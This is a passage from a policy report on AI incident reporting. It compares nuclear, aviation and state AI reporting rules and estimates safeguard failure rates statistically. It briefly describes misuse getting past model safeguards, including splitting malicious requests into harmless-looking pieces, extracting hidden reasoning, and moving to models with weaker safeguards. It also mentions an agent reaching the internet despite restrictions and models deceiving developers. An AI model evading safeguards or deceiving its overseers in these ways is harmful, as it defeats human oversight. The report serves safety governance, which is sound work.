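If those models accounted for 20% of use, the chance would be about one in 7,500, and the absence of cases would be strong evidence. Anthropic did not give their share of use. It also chose the cases because they were notable or new, so they are not a random sample of misuse.

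Individual cases provide better evidence that the safeguards had an effect. Researchers at Zhipu, a Chinese AI company, tried to copy Fable's hacking abilities and gave up after the safeguards degraded their results. They switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they considered those models' safeguards weaker. In another case, classifiers on the stronger Claude models confined a researcher working on bird flu to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic judged that these weaker models gave limited help, mainly with study design and data analysis.

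These cases also show why the incident rate under one tier can overstate that tier's benefit. Suppose ten groups misuse a model, and a new classifier leads three to give up and five to switch to a weaker model. The count for the protected model falls by 80%, but the number of groups misusing any model falls by only 30%. The groups that switched may do less damage with the weaker model, but researchers would have to track them, including on other companies' models, to find out.

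### Blocked attempts as near-miss data

Developers see far more attempted misuse than completed harm, so blocked attempts are a promising source of near-miss data. But a crude request that the first classifier easily stops is not a near miss, because the safeguard worked. The cases in Anthropic's September report fall at different points on the range from routine blocks to completed harm.

| Case | How far it got | Suggested entry |
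|---|---|---|
| Grant application to enhance the chikungunya virus | The classifier blocked every related exchange in May; Claude later gave editorial help with the research | Blocked attempt, then a partial bypass |
| Iranian surveillance software | Claude refused nine of ten openly malicious requests, but helped when the user split up the work | Safeguard failure, outcome unknown |
| Guided rocket software in Yemen | The safeguards blocked many requests but not all; the test launch apparently failed | Near miss |
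| Attempt to extract Claude's hidden reasoning | Most of over 12,000 requests failed; some worked, and a larger attack followed | Safeguard failure followed by misuse |

The entry for the chikungunya case would have changed within weeks, because the platform that had sent the blocked request regained access within days of Anthropic's ban, and the platform's developer began sending biology questions to models with looser safeguards. If the record had been closed in May, it would have shown the case only as a success for the classifier.

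Easily blocked requests are still useful because they supply the denominator for a safeguard's failure rate:

failure rate = harmful requests that got through / all harmful requests

In the Iranian case, the rate was one in ten for openly malicious requests and higher when the user broke the work into harmless-looking pieces, as GTG-1002 had done a year earlier. A rate based only on openly malicious requests would therefore overstate the protection against a skilled attacker. Figures for each group should also be kept separate, because one persistent attacker could dominate the total.

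Developers could exclude false alarms more easily by counting only requests from accounts they had investigated and banned. For the 832 accounts, Anthropic could publish the number of harmful requests blocked and allowed, by model version and safeguard. These counts would leave out attackers Anthropic never found, but they would be a much better basis for comparing tiers than the number of bans.

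### Reasons for withholding detail

In its biological cases, Anthropic named some viruses, such as chikungunya, but withheld the countries, the institutions and more specific details of the agents and techniques. The people involved were working scientists whom it did not accuse of intending harm, and it feared that identifying them or their laboratories could endanger them. Guru and colleagues also anonymised their data to protect users' identities. In a case involving fraudulent dating apps, Anthropic described how the apps had evaded app store reviews but shared some identifying details, such as the publishers' store identities, only with Apple and Google.

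These are good reasons to withhold names and methods, but they do not apply to counts of blocked requests by model and tier. Publishing those counts could direct attackers to a developer's weakest safeguards. Zhipu's researchers did look for weaker safeguards, although they found them without published counts. A developer could avoid this risk by giving the counts to a regulator in confidence.

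## Nuclear event reports and aviation near-miss reports

The American nuclear and aviation industries have made opposite choices about whether safety reports should identify who was involved. Nuclear plant operators must report a long list of problems to their regulator, which publishes the reports with the plant's name. Pilots and other aviation workers can choose to report to NASA, which removes their identities and destroys the originals. Researchers can calculate incident rates from the nuclear reports but not from the aviation reports, though the aviation reports include many frank accounts of mistakes that caused no harm.

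### What a nuclear operator must report

An operator has 60 days from discovering an event to send a licensee event report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), under the federal rule reproduced in eCFR's *Licensee event report system*. Reportable events include:

- a shutdown required by the plant's technical specifications (the operating limits in its licence), or operation outside those limits;
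- serious degradation of the plant's main safety barriers;
- the activation of an emergency system, with exceptions such as planned tests;
- any condition that "could have prevented the fulfillment of the safety function" of a system needed to shut down the reactor, remove heat, contain radioactivity or limit an accident;
- a single cause that disables parts of several safety systems, or two independent parts of one.

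None of these requires anyone to be harmed, whereas three of California's four kinds of incident do.

The rule generally doesn't require an operator to report the failure of one component if duplicate equipment in the same system was working. An AI rule with the same exception might leave out Model K's near miss, in which a request got past the classifier and later monitoring caught it. A jailbreak that defeated both the classifier and the monitoring at once would still be reportable, because a single cause had disabled two barriers.

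The required contents are much closer to a usable record than anything the AI laws require. The table's right-hand column lists a possible AI equivalent for each item.

| Nuclear report | AI equivalent |
|---|---|
| Operating conditions before the event | Customer use, internal use or a test |
| Equipment already out of action that contributed | Safeguards switched off or reduced |
| Make and model of each failed component | Version of the classifier or monitor that failed |
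| Safety systems that started during the event | Safeguards that worked |
| Other equipment that could have done the same job | Remaining layers of the tier |
| How the operator discovered each failure | Whether monitoring, a user or an outsider noticed |

A report with all the entries in the right-hand column would come close to describing the safeguard tier in force, even if the developer had never named it. The nuclear rule also lets the NRC demand more information in writing when an event is unusually complex or significant.

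### From a report to the probability of core damage

The NRC uses these reports to estimate how close each event came to damaging a reactor's core. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme after a review committee recommended such analysis in 1978 and the Three Mile Island accident followed in 1979. NRC's *Accident Sequence Precursor Program Summary Description* (2024) sets out the process:

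1. Idaho National Laboratory screens 100 to 200 reports a year for signs of higher risk, such as a loss of outside power. About 85% go no further.
2. An NRC analyst reviews the rest, sometimes using a simple calculation with pessimistic assumptions to rule an event out. The analyst also checks whether other equipment was out of action at the same time.
3. For the remaining events, the analyst adjusts a computer model of that particular plant to match what happened. The model treats failures that occurred as certain, but equipment that worked keeps its chance of failing.
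4. Other staff check the analysis. If the event is a precursor, the operator has 30 days to comment before the NRC publishes the result.

When something has disrupted the plant, such as a loss of outside power, the result is the conditional core damage probability, the chance that the disruption would have led to core damage. When equipment was out of action but nothing disrupted the plant, the result is the increase in the probability of core damage over the time it was unavailable. A generator broken for 90 days therefore counts for more than one broken for a day.

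An event with a result of at least one in a million (10^-6) is normally a precursor, although the threshold for disruptions is higher at some plants. The NRC calls an event an important precursor at 10^-4 and a significant precursor at 10^-3, and it reports significant precursors to Congress. As of 2024, the most recent significant precursor listed was the 2002 discovery of a badly degraded reactor vessel head at the Davis-Besse plant, with a result of 6 × 10^-3.

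#### The storm at Duane Arnold

On 10 August 2020, a severe windstorm damaged all six sources of outside power at the Duane Arnold nuclear plant in Iowa. The reactor shut down automatically and two emergency diesel generators powered the safety systems. Debris then clogged a strainer in one generator's cooling water supply, cutting the flow from 1,100 to 800 gallons a minute, and operators bypassed the strainer. Outside power returned to the safety systems after about 25 hours.

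The event did not damage the core. Hunter (2021), in *Loss of Offsite Power caused by High Winds during Derecho*, estimated how likely damage had been by entering the facts of the event into the plant's risk model.

| What happened | Setting in the model |
|---|---|
| The storm cut off outside power | Certain |
| One strainer clogged | Certain |
| Operators bypassed the strainer | 1 in 1,000 chance of failing to do so |
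| Outside power stayed off for the first 12 hours | Certain |
| Power could have been restored by 24 hours | 2 in 1,000 chance of failing to do so |
| Both generators kept running | Each could still have failed |

The mean estimate of the probability of core damage was 8 × 10^-4, or about 1 in 1,250. In the most likely sequence of failures, which accounted for about 35% of the total, both generators and both high-pressure water injection systems fail and power is not restored within 30 minutes.

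The calculation also shows how much one safeguard reduced the risk. Duane Arnold had portable generators and pumps for long power cuts, though the staff did not need them that day. Without this equipment, the estimate would have been 7.8 × 10^-3, nearly ten times as high. Calibrating a safeguard tier requires figures like this, and this one came from an event in which nobody used the safeguard.

The estimate is uncertain, with a 90% range from 1 × 10^-4 to 2 × 10^-3, a factor of 20. There was little data on the portable equipment, and the model used placeholder values for the chance that people would fail to operate it properly. Multiplying those values by five raised the result by 135%. The final estimate fell just below the threshold for a significant precursor. NRC's *Public Meeting on Risk Insights Associated with DAEC Derecho* had given a preliminary estimate of 1 × 10^-3, which would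 have met the threshold, but that estimate did not account for the possibility of restoring outside power within 24 hours.

An official could analyse Model K's near miss in the same way. The classifier's failure is certain, because it happened. Suppose that later monitoring misses one such request in 50, and that one in 1,000 of the missed requests leads to serious harm:

1 × 0.02 × 0.001 = 0.00002

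The chance of serious harm was then one in 50,000, but it would have been one in 1,000 if monitoring had been off. If an incident report left out whether monitoring was running, the estimate would be uncertain by a factor of 50.

### Turning nuclear reports into rates

The NRC knows how many reactors there are and when they run, so it can divide the number of events by exposure. Hunter (2025), in *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*, counted 74 precursors from 2015 to 2024. Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report* puts the number of US reactors at 95. If that number had been constant, the rate would be:

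74 / (95 reactors × 10 years) ≈ 0.08 per reactor-year

That is about one precursor for every 13 years of reactor operation. The true rate is probably a little lower, because the country had more reactors earlier in the decade.

Failure rates for individual components work the same way, but with running hours as the exposure. Suppose that 200 emergency generators each run for 50 hours a year, and 25 of them fail while running over five years:

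25 / (200 × 50 × 5) = 1 failure per 2,000 hours

A generator that has to run for 24 hours would then have about a 1.2% chance of failing. An analyst can put that figure into a plant's risk model, so data on routine failures improve the estimate of how likely a serious event is.

A count of precursors can still misrepresent risk. Two of the 74 precursors, both losses of outside power, account for about 65% of the total risk. A regulator counting AI near misses would need to weight each by how close it came to causing harm, or it could overlook a few very dangerous events among dozens of minor ones.

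The NRC also doesn't rely on operators' reports alone. Operators filed 165 reports in 2024, and nine of the events in them were precursors. The NRC learned of a tenth precursor, a generator failure at the Waterford plant in Louisiana, through an inspection finding. The operator had issued no event report for it. The American AI laws don't provide for comparable inspectors, and even Illinois's auditors don't have to look for unreported incidents.

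### NASA's confidential reports

In October 1974, a United Airlines flight had an incident similar to the one that led to the crash of TWA Flight 514 two months later. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, United shared the warning only within the company. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, set up a reporting programme in May 1975, but the FAA could also punish the pilots who reported to it. NASA, which cannot punish pilots, took over the reports in April 1976 as the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS).

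Anyone involved in aviation, including air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew, can send NASA a report. Two analysts screen each report within five working days and may phone the sender to clarify details. NASA then removes identifying information, returns the part of the form with the sender's name as proof of submission, and destroys the original. Selected reports go into a public database.

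The FAA rewards reporting with limited immunity. It can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it will not impose a fine or suspend the pilot's licence if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of competence;
- the FAA had not found the pilot in violation in the previous five years;
- the pilot sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation or of learning about it.

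The protection therefore covers honest mistakes but not recklessness or serious harm. It also gives people a reason to report quickly, before they know whether anyone else noticed.

NASA received about 400 reports a month in the early days and 8,841 a month in 2023. It now generally receives more than 10,000 a month, according to *CALLBACK*, the reporting system's newsletter, and has received more than 2.3 million in total.

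#### Why the counts do not give rates

The growth in reports does not mean that flying has become more dangerous, because the number of reports also depends on the number of flights. Reports fell 39%, from 107,879 in 2019 to 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's fleet. A reader who didn't know the number of flights could mistake that drop for a great improvement in safety.

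Nobody knows what share of incidents people report, so knowing the number of flights would not fully solve the problem. The FAA lists several reasons, including that some people don't know about the system and some groups are more motivated to report than others. It advises that the data "should not generally be used to determine distributions or trends". NASA also cautions against using its counts to infer how common a problem is, and warns users of *ASRS Database Online* that it does not verify the reports.

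Smaller voluntary programmes have the same difficulty. Monthly reports to the Air Charter Safety Foundation (ACSF), which collects them from charter and business flights, fell from 210 in January 2025 to 146 in June. ACSF's *ASAP Mid Year Safety Review* (2025) gives better safety, seasonal effects and lower participation as possible explanations, but the report counts alone are not enough to tell them apart.

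#### What the reports are good for

A single report can reveal a hazard, and the hazard can be fixed without knowing how often it has caused confusion. By the end of 2023, NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts to organisations that could act on them, about one for every 280 reports received. One report led Los Angeles airport to enlarge and move a painted X that marked closed pavement. In another case, pilots' and controllers' charts showed different directions for the same holding pattern near Chicago, and the FAA arranged to correct the charts.

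The reports also explain why people made mistakes, which equipment records often cannot do. NASA's *Acquisition and Use of Incident Data* notes that crew members may die in an accident and survivors may fear admitting an error. After a near miss, the people involved can describe what they saw and misunderstood.

A near-miss reporting system for AI could collect accounts from developers' employees, contractors and outside testers. An engineer might report that colleagues routinely silence a monitor that raises too many false alarms, or that a test environment has an unintended internet connection. Such a report would be valuable even if no failure rate could be calculated from it, because other developers could check for the same problem right away.

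### What removing identities costs

NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service surveyed pilots to try to measure how often safety problems occurred, instead of waiting for reports. Such measurements were needed because, as the National Academies' *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) explains, fatal airline accidents are too rare to give timely feedback on a new procedure or piece of equipment.

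NASA edited the survey data to protect the pilots before releasing it. The public version left out how many flight legs (trips from take-off to landing) each pilot had flown. Legs were the right measure of exposure for several kinds of event, so the National Academies concluded that nobody could calculate the rates of those events from the public data. The release also grouped responses by year, which was too coarse for a sensitive analysis of trends. The reviewers recommended against using the public data to estimate any rates or trends. California's anonymised yearly summaries could have the same limitations.

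Removing details does not guarantee anonymity. IRE (2019), an organisation of investigative journalists, notes that NASA's database omits exact dates and flight numbers, but that some journalists have found more precise information in FAA databases, news reports and interviews.

It would be even easier to identify an AI developer. NASA's database removed the make and model of aircraft until 1995 and has kept them since. Those details reveal little about a pilot's identity, because thousands of pilots may fly the same type. But a report that names Claude Mythos 5 also identifies Anthropic, and without the model version nobody can link the incident to a safeguard tier. A reporting system for AI incidents can keep the technical details and still hide which employee sent a report, but anyone who sees those details will know which company it concerns.

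This suggests that the two kinds of reports should serve different purposes. Developers could file compulsory reports that identify the model and its safeguards, while individuals could confidentially report what the compulsory reports leave out. NASA's *Case for Confidential Incident Reporting* similarly describes confidential reports as complementary to mandatory, statistical and monitoring data.

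### A trusted body that keeps the full record

An independent body can keep the identified records, do the calculations and publish only the results, so regulators do not have to choose between publishing every detail and destroying it.

The closest model is in offshore oil and gas. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), a federal statistical agency that does not regulate drilling, runs a programme called SafeOCS that covers failures of safety equipment. BTS's *Precursor Safety Data Publications* lists yearly reports on these failures alongside estimated counts of the components in use, so readers can estimate failure rates.

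Airlines have a similar arrangement for data shared through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. According to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*, accident investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board can obtain summarised data case by case under a November 2012 agreement. Approved researchers could also work with more detailed records. In response to NASA's worries about the confidentiality of its pilot survey, *Aviation Safety*, a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, said that other agencies had found ways to release sensitive data to appropriate researchers.

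An AI body of this kind could collect complete incident records and usage figures from every developer and publish, for example, the overall failure rate of their real-time classifiers. Developers would probably be more candid if the body could not pass their near-miss reports to enforcers.

A company could use the confidential channel to shield serious misconduct from penalties. The aviation rules sensibly address this risk by excluding accidents, crimes and deliberate violations from protection. AI developers could likewise report any incident with serious harm directly to the regulator and send only near misses to the independent body. The immunity would have to work differently, though, because NASA's system protects individuals from losing their licences, whereas an AI developer is a company with lawyers and a commercial interest in how its safety record looks.

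Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) drew lessons for AI from consumer products and energy in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*. They concluded that policy should build on industry's expertise but include strong ways to verify companies' safety claims independently. They supported adverse event reporting, which means collecting reports of harm after a product is in use, because even perfectly designed safety policies cannot prevent every serious outcome. They expected the reports to show where existing regulators could act and where new powers might be needed.

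The expert group that Governor Newsom convened proposed combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary ones from users, which resembles the nuclear and aviation systems combined. Bommasani and colleagues also advised that thresholds, including those for adverse event reporting, should be based on a clear policy goal, and that officials should be able to replace them as the technology changes.

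### How far the comparison goes

The NRC can wait ten years to collect 74 precursors because reactors change slowly. One year produces only about seven, and chance alone could easily move that number by 70% in either direction. By contrast, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-6 Astra seven months apart, with different safeguards. AI models accumulate exposure much faster than reactors, since millions of people can use the same model at once. But each change to the model or its safeguards starts a new count, so an AI regulator would need to collect data on near misses that happen often and analyse it within months.

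Nuclear analysts also have well-tested models of how accidents develop. They know which pumps can cool a reactor and roughly how soon the core would be damaged without them. Nobody has a comparably reliable model of how a missed request could lead to a biological attack, so the one-in-1,000 figure in the Model K example would be largely a guess in practice. An official could still compare two near misses of the same kind, because an error in that figure would affect both estimates equally.

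People who misuse AI models study the defences and choose the weakest one, which makes the risk they pose harder to estimate than that of a chance event like the storm at Duane Arnold. The precursor programme leaves out security-related reports, so it offers no tested method for estimating the risk from deliberate attacks. Its methods probably transfer best to accidents, such as a misconfigured test environment or a filter that someone forgot to turn on.

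The short life of AI models would matter less if researchers calculated failure rates for safeguards instead of models. Engineers can combine the failures of similar generators at many nuclear plants, including plants that have since closed. Researchers could do the same for a classifier used with several models, provided that each report named the classifier's version and the researchers checked that it worked about equally well on each model.

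## The regimes compared, with a worked estimate

None of the four regimes requires an incident report to state the safeguard tier in force or the exposure. The regimes differ in how much of that information an official could get another way. The EU column below covers signatories of the Code of Practice, because the AI Act does not list what other companies' reports must contain.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
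|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Model required; version implied | Not required | Not required, but the state could probably add it by rule | Not required |
| Tier in force | Not required; the Model Report may show it | Not required | Not required, but the state could probably add it by rule | Not required; a yearly audit may show departures from the plan |
| Safeguard failure | Required in the final report | Not required | Not required, but the state could probably add it by rule | Not required |
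| Near misses | Only patterns connected to a serious incident | Only some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Same as California | Same as California |
| Exposure | Not required | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Access for regulators | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services, which may share with state and federal bodies | DIGIT, which may share with any government body | Emergency management agency and Attorney General, who may share with state and federal bodies |
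| Access for researchers | No regular access | Anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2028 | Anonymised yearly summary from 2029, and redacted audit reports |

Only the EU requires developers to explain which safeguard failed. It is less clear whether an EU report must identify the model version. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) describes a Commission form with fields for software versions and the date of detection, and cites the template for models with systemic risk. But the paper also mentions a serial number and an EU database ID, which fit the Commission's separate form for high-risk systems much better. The template for models with systemic risk may therefore have no version field.

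New York requires the same four fields as California, but its oversight office, DIGIT, has rulemaking power that the other two states' agencies lack. Illinois requires slightly less, because its act says the state's reporting form must cover internal use but doesn't list internal use among the three items that a developer's report "shall include". A developer could argue that it may leave that field blank, although it is the only one that gives any indication of which safeguards were running.

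DIGIT can also share reports most widely, and could in principle send one to the AI Office.

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, an assessment published in November, includes among its criteria whether reporting covers near misses and whether officials have published records of specific incidents. Both criteria are sensible, but a country could meet them even if its records never mentioned a safeguard.

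### Ten model-years without an incident

Suppose that models under one tier run for a total of 10 model-years, such as five models for two years each, and nobody reports an incident. If incidents happen independently at a rate of r per model-year, the chance of seeing none is e^(−10r). The upper 95% bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

e^(−10r) = 0.05

r = ln(20) / 10 ≈ 3 / 10 = 0.3 per model-year

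The record would therefore be compatible with one catastrophe every three or four years per model. To support a claim that the rate is below one in 1,000 model-years, a developer would need about 3,000 model-years without an incident. That would take a century with 30 models running at once, and developers replace their models within months.

The calculation also assumes that the regulator would have heard about every incident. This is reasonable for a catastrophe but not for a near miss. If only 30% of near misses reach the regulator, the same empty record gives a bound of one per model-year:

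3 / (10 × 0.3) = 1

### How many incidents a comparison needs

Researchers can compare two tiers without waiting for a catastrophe if the tiers produce enough lesser incidents. Suppose both tiers have the same exposure and the stricter one halves the incident rate. A common standard for detecting that difference is a two-sided 5% test with 80% power, which has a 5% chance of showing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real halving.

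1. If the tiers are equally good, each incident has a 1/2 chance of coming from the stricter tier. If the stricter tier halves the rate, the chance is 1/3, because it has one incident for every two under the looser tier.
2. Among N incidents, the stricter tier's share varies by chance. Its standard error is 0.5/√N if the tiers are equal, and √(1/3 × 2/3)/√N ≈ 0.471/√N if the stricter tier halves the rate.
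3. The test finds an improvement if the share is at least 1.96 standard errors below 1/2. For this to happen 80% of the time, the expected share of 1/3 must be another 0.84 standard errors below that cut-off.

The gap between 1/2 and 1/3 must cover both distances:

1/2 − 1/3 = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × 0.471) / √N

√N ≈ 1.376 / 0.167 ≈ 8.25

N ≈ 68

About 45 of the 68 incidents would come from the looser tier and 23 from the stricter one. The same method gives the numbers for smaller and larger improvements:

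| Reduction in the incident rate | Total incidents needed | Looser tier | Stricter tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 382 | 218 | 164 |
| 50% | 68 | 45 | 23 |
| 90% | 9 | 8 | 1 |

American nuclear plants took ten years to produce 74 precursors, barely enough to detect that one of two equal groups of plants had half the other's rate. Larger improvements take far fewer incidents to detect. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra failed to refuse just over a fifth as many requests as its predecessor did. About 16 incidents would be enough to detect a drop of that size in real use.

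The number of incidents needed rises quickly when exposure is unequal. The invented Model K had 40 million conversations a month under its stricter tier and one million, in vetted laboratories, under its looser one. To detect that the stricter tier halves the incident rate, a researcher would need about 430 incidents, because only around 20 of them would come from the laboratories.

The incidents must also be independent. If each new jailbreak leads to five incidents on average, the researcher needs roughly 68 jailbreaks, or 340 incidents.

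### When detection reverses the ranking

Suppose now that the stricter tier has 10 true incidents and its developer detects 90% of them, while the looser tier has 20 and its developer detects 30%. Both developers report everything they detect:

stricter tier: 10 × 0.9 = 9 reports

looser tier: 20 × 0.3 = 6 reports

The stricter tier has half as many incidents but detects three times the share of them, so it produces 50% more reports and looks less safe when the tiers are ranked by report count.

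Collecting more reports makes this error worse. A careful researcher would dismiss a difference of 9 against 6 because it could be due to chance. With ten times the data, the counts would be 90 against 60, and the test described above would find a statistically significant difference in the wrong direction.

The researcher can recover the true figures by dividing each count by its detection rate (9 / 0.9 = 10 and 6 / 0.3 = 20), but someone has to estimate those rates first. Testers could stage 20 safeguard failures under each tier without telling the monitoring team, then count how many the team finds. If it found six of the 20 under the looser tier, the true detection rate could be from about 12% to 54%, and the looser tier's six reports would then represent between 11 and 50 incidents. Even this rough estimate would give the researcher reason to distrust the raw ranking, though real attackers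 may be harder to notice than testers.

A report should also state how the developer learned of the incident, because this can reveal weak monitoring. *FLARE-AI* (2026), an audit of existing AI incident forms, checks whether they record the discovery method. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services by Yan and colleagues (2025), in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of production incidents. If most reports about one tier came from victims and journalists, the developer's monitors would probably also be missing many incidents that nobody else noticed.

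### What a single report can show

Some claims about safeguards can be tested without a rate. If a developer claims that a classifier blocks every request for a certain toxin disguised as fiction, one request that gets through disproves the claim. Similarly, we don't need to know how many agents OpenAI was running in July 2026 to conclude that its tighter restrictions had not blocked the agents' route to the internet.

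The report has to establish which version of the safeguard was running, or the developer can reply that it has since replaced it.

Most developers claim only that a safeguard blocks nearly all attempts. A single failure can still be strong evidence against such a claim if the number of attempts is known. Suppose that a developer claims a 99.9% success rate and one of ten independent attempts gets through. If the claim were true, the chance of at least one failure would be about 1%:

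1 − 0.999^10 ≈ 0.01

In 10,000 attempts, by contrast, the developer should expect about ten failures, so one would be a good result.

Root cause analyses can also show which safeguards need repair. If four of six reports about a tier describe users getting past the classifier by disguising requests in the same way, and account monitoring caught all four incidents, the classifier is the layer to repair first.

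Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan's *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that reports give the exact model and system version, partly so that investigators can reconstruct the incident. Investigators with the same version and software could also repeat the incident, switching on each safeguard in turn. According to Sidhu and colleagues, the paper's framework separates three kinds of problem: those in how developers built the system, such as its training data; those in its surroundings, such as malicious instructions hidden in a webpage; and the agent's own errors, such as misreading a request. A stricter classifier might stop the hidden instructions but would do little about a misread request.

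### Fields in the proposed formats

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) has published a common format that governments can use for compulsory or voluntary incident reports. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the format's 29 criteria, chosen from 88 candidates. Only seven are compulsory: a title, a description, the AI system's connection to the incident, the submitter's details, supporting material, severity, and the type of harm.

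The format handles near misses better than any of the four regimes. Its severity scale starts with a "hazard", an event that could plausibly lead to harm, so the form can record a safeguard failure that harmed nobody. It is much weaker on linkage, because the date and the system's name and version are optional and there is no field for safeguards. On exposure, it offers only an optional choice between levels of deployment, from a pilot project to widespread use across sectors or countries, and two tiers of the same chatbot would probably fall at the same level.

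The framework probably lacks a safeguard field because Perset and colleagues took its criteria from four sources that don't exist to test developers' safeguards: a scheme for classifying AI systems, a public database of AI incidents, a portal for product recalls and a monitor of news reports. But the framework allows governments to make more criteria compulsory, so a regulator could adopt it, require the date and version, and add a field for safeguards.

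Sidhu and colleagues propose a template that comes closer to a usable record. Reporters must give the model version and either give the detection date or mark it as unknown. Optional fields cover the safeguards relevant to the incident, the system's level of autonomy and its access to tools. An incident number connects the initial, follow-up and final reports. The template records how many people an incident affected, but not how much the system was used without incident, so it still has no exposure figure.

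Their guidelines for monitoring may be even more useful than the template. They recommend that developers keep a complete, timestamped, tamper-evident log of changes to the model, its safety layers and its tools. An investigator could use such a log months later to look up which tier was in force at the time of an incident, even if the report left it out.

### The smallest change in each regime

One extra field in an incident report, containing a code, could connect the report to such a log. The developer would assign a code to each combination of model version and safeguards and record the dates when it was in use. For Model K, "K2.1-A" could mean version 2.1 with the real-time classifier on, and "K2.1-B" the same version in vetted laboratories with the classifier off. If the developer replaced the classifier, it would assign a new code. When safeguards vary by account, as they do for GPT-6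 Astra, the code would describe the settings for the account involved.

The table shows who could add this field to each regime's reports.

| Regime | Smallest change | Who can make it | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Add the code and the Model Report's version number to the reporting template | European Commission | Developers may treat fields beyond the Code's list as optional |
| California | Add an optional field to the online form | Office of Emergency Services | Probably needs the Legislature to make it compulsory |
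| New York | Require the code in a follow-up report | DIGIT, by rule | A developer could challenge the rule in court |
| Illinois | Add an optional field to the reporting form | Emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General | Probably needs the General Assembly to make it compulsory |

In the EU, the AI Office can already request the information from any provider under Article 91, so the template would mainly save time. The log would need a small addition to the AI Office's Code, which requires signatories to keep previous versions of their general model documentation for 10 years. Extending that rule to descriptions of safeguards would preserve the history an investigator needs.

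The Illinois agency could also ask for a list of codes in the disclosure statement that large developers must file. Developers must include "all the information required by the Agency" and, as Morrison Foerster note, renew the statement every year or when it changes materially. As with New York's similar statement, a court might limit the request to the kinds of business details that the law lists. The agencies in both states must also recommend any updates to their laws in their yearly reports, where they could ask for a compulsory field.

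A code makes it possible to link incidents, but calculating an incident rate also requires knowing how much use occurred under each code, including codes with no incidents. In the three states, a developer could attach a short table of agent hours by code to its regular summaries of risk from internal use. The AI Office could request the same table for customer use, while the states would have to rely on voluntary figures or, in New York, a rule.

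### Objections to the extra fields

#### Security

A government file on safeguard failures would help attackers if it leaked. The code reduces this risk because it is of little use without the developer's log. The prompt that defeated a classifier can also stay at the company. Illinois lets developers require auditors to read sensitive material on company premises and lets them restrict note-taking and copying. Officials who need to see a prompt could work under the same conditions.

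#### Trade secrets

Usage figures are commercially sensitive, since they could show competitors which products are growing. But calibration does not require precise figures. A count of nine incidents has a standard error of about three, or a third of the count, so rounding the usage figure by 10% would add little to the uncertainty in the rate.

#### Less candour

A developer that lists the safeguards that were off may be admitting that it broke its own safety framework. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois law, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation of this kind, so its lawyers would have good reason to keep its answers vague. A factual code that officials can check against a log is harder to make vague than a written description. GovAI's suggested safe harbours would also help.

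Companies might also put less effort into looking for incidents. Arnold and Llerena warn that if a reporting duty depends on a risk assessment with no minimum standard, a company has an incentive to skip the assessment or do it less rigorously. The same incentive applies to monitoring, and leaving out the extra fields would not remove it. Setting minimum standards for monitoring and testing it with staged failures would address the incentive more directly.

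#### Burden

Sidhu and colleagues acknowledge that a wider reporting duty can burden companies and the officials who review their reports. But adding a code does not increase the number of reportable incidents, and a developer that keeps a log can fill in the code within minutes. Setting up the log and counting use by code would take more work, though software can do most of the counting afterwards.

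Near misses would add far more reports. Developers could send totals for each code every few months and save individual reports for the most serious cases. Arnold and Llerena also favour periodic reporting for information about unreleased models, citing METR's argument that it saves time and avoids rushed assessments before a release. For calibration, quarterly totals would be nearly as useful as separate reports if developers used the same definition of a near miss and counted repeated uses of one jailbreak separately from new ones.
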